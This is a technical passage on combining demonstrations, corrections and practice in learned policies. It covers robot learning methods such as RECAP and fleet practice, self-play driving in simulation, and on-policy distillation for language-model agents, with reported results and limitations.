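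Sometimes no reward is available during use. Yoon and Seo treat the robot's own runs as demonstrations of uncertain quality. When their program detects a distribution shift, a second network estimates how expert-like each new step is, and the policy imitates the steps with higher estimates more strongly. This needs no human labels. But a good recovery from the verge may look unlike anything the expert did, and the program could then give it too little weight.

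### Trying actions in a simulator

Simulated outcomes are useful for driving because learning from real collisions would be dangerous. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), researchers at Waymo trained a policy with data from more than 100,000 miles of city driving. They trained it both to imitate the recorded drivers and to earn a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. For the reward, the policy drove in simulation, so training could include its mistakes and their results.

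Imitation alone did well in easy driving situations, which the demonstrations covered thoroughly. In the hardest situations, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38%. The reward provided a training signal for near-collisions, which were rare in the demonstrations because careful drivers seldom have them.

Later work removed the demonstrations altogether. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a policy that learned by driving 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation among copies of itself. It beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any human driving, and in simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. These results are strong evidence that simulated experience can replace demonstrations when the simulator is good enough. But the 17.5-year average would not reflect any fault shared by the training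 and test simulators.

A robot that handles household objects rarely has such a simulator, but a learned world model can take its place. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy on demonstrations and then trained it further with feedback from a world model. The average success rate on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. Success rose from 22.0% to 68.0% on a laptop task and from 23.3% to 48.9% on Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into position. The tests used a real robot, so the gains don't depend on the world model's estimates of success.

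### Robots that learn from practice

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has combined demonstrations, corrections and practice in one system. Its large robot model π\*0.6 turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then improved it on particular tasks with a method called RECAP:

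1. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each run as a success or failure and sometimes takes control to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain before success. Failed runs get a very low value.
3. The program estimates the advantage of each recorded action, meaning how much better things went than the value network expected. It labels the action "positive" if the advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Corrections always count as positive.
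4. The policy learns to predict all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. In use, the robot asks for a positive action.

Suppose the value network predicts that 100 steps remain. If 50 steps later it predicts 30 more, the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations, so the advantage is 20. If it predicts 80 more, the advantage is −30.

The value network learns from the outcomes of whole runs and never has to value an untried action, so it avoids the extrapolation errors that ruined value learning on the Hopper data. Lucky outcomes can still make a bad action look good, as they did with return-conditioned policies. If a bridge holds in 90% of crossings, most crossings may earn a positive label even though the average crossing scores −1. This problem should be smaller when the same movement nearly always has the same result.

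The laundry test is the clearest evidence that practice alone can help, because it used no corrections. The robots folded T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 runs. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and successful folds per hour rose by 50% over both rounds. In the cardboard box assembly test, each round had 600 unassisted runs and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second. On espresso making and a more varied laundry task, RECAP more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate.

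RECAP could also remove a specific fault. The starting policy often folded a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time when success required the collar to face up. On the ordinary laundry task, weighted cloning, which IQL also uses, did worse than RECAP with the same data. Weighted cloning reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly.

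The system still relied on people to judge the runs, reset the scene and make corrections. It also explored little beyond the natural variation in the policy's actions, which is reasonable only when the demonstrations have already taught the robot roughly what to do.

### Faster practice and larger fleets

A successor method focuses on the hardest few seconds of a task. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the large model stays fixed and passes a short summary of its observations to two much smaller networks. One adjusts the large model's proposed movement, and the other estimates the movement's value. The small networks can update hundreds of times a second, so the robot can improve after every attempt.

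Training the robot to plug in an Ethernet cable took two hours and used only 15 minutes of robot data. After training, a typical attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for people controlling the robot remotely. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration in the dataset, which a policy that copied the demonstrations perfectly could not have achieved.

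Practice data can also go into the next fixed dataset. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single general model trained partly on runs from RECAP. Each run was labeled with notes on its speed and quality, so the model could learn from poor runs without treating them as good examples. The general model matched the success rates of the separate RECAP models on laundry, espresso and box tasks, and was sometimes faster.

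*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests demonstrations, corrections and practice in sequence, with up to 96 robots sharing one policy. Demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3% on five tasks. The average rose to 81.0% with a form of DAgger in which people took over when the robot went wrong, and to 97.3% after the robots practised without further corrections.

| Task | Robots practising | After corrections | After practice |
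|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Each figure comes from 120 trials on two robots that had not collected training data. People operating the robots remotely averaged about 81%, so the final policies were more reliable than these operators.

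The practice stage is close to cloning. People label each run as a success or failure, and the policy imitates only the successful ones. When a run fails, the program takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end and searches the successful runs for similar moments. Training then uses those moments more often, so the policy trains more on actions that worked for another robot in situations like the one before the failure.

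Improving through practice requires a policy that already succeeds fairly often, and enough robots to find solutions to most of the problems it faces. With eight robots, practice made the policy worse on the stool and phone-box tasks. Success at phone packing reached 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96. Each fleet practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data.

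*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports average success rates 11.5 percentage points lower for RECAP and 12.3 points lower for the small-network method. The researchers used their own versions of both, with a single round of RECAP and one robot for the small-network method, so the comparison is weak evidence about which algorithm is best. The improvement from 81.0% to 97.3% doesn't depend on that comparison.

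### Language models that act

A language model's state is the text so far, and its action is the next token. Fine-tuning a model on recorded expert runs is therefore behaviour cloning, usually with log loss. For an agent that browses websites or uses software, the state also includes the result of each click or command. A recorded run shows what followed the expert's click, but not what would have followed a different one.

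*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) fills in some of those missing results. The model proposes alternative actions at states from the expert's runs, carries them out and records what happens, with no need for a reward. One version of the method trains the model to predict these results before it learns the expert's actions. Another has the model use the results to explain why the expert's action was better, then trains it on both the explanation and the action.

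Tests covered eight environments. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, learning to predict results raised a small model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. Reinforcement learning also reached better final performance when it started from such models than from ordinary clones. But the second version assumes the expert was right. If an action the expert didn't take was better, the model would learn to argue for the worse one.

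On-policy distillation resembles DAgger with a larger model, the teacher, as the expert. The student model writes an answer, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each step. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets guidance on text it produces, including its mistakes, whereas ordinary distillation trains it only on text the teacher wrote.

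The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's language-model team, compares these approaches on a small model, tested on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. The methods in the second and third rows both start from the model in the first row.

| Training | Correct in one attempt | At least one correct in 64 attempts | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 55.0% | 90.0% | Not given |
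| Adding reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| Adding on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time, but it needs a stronger teacher, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. Reinforcement learning made the model answer correctly more often, but did not increase the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts.

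Ni and colleagues cite similar evidence that reinforcement learning on large pretrained models often makes existing behaviour more likely instead of reliably discovering new behaviour. Longer training or stronger exploration can help, but a policy learns from an action's outcome only if it tries that action. If the cart's clone takes the bridge once in 10,000 runs, it will need 10,000 runs on average to see the first result.
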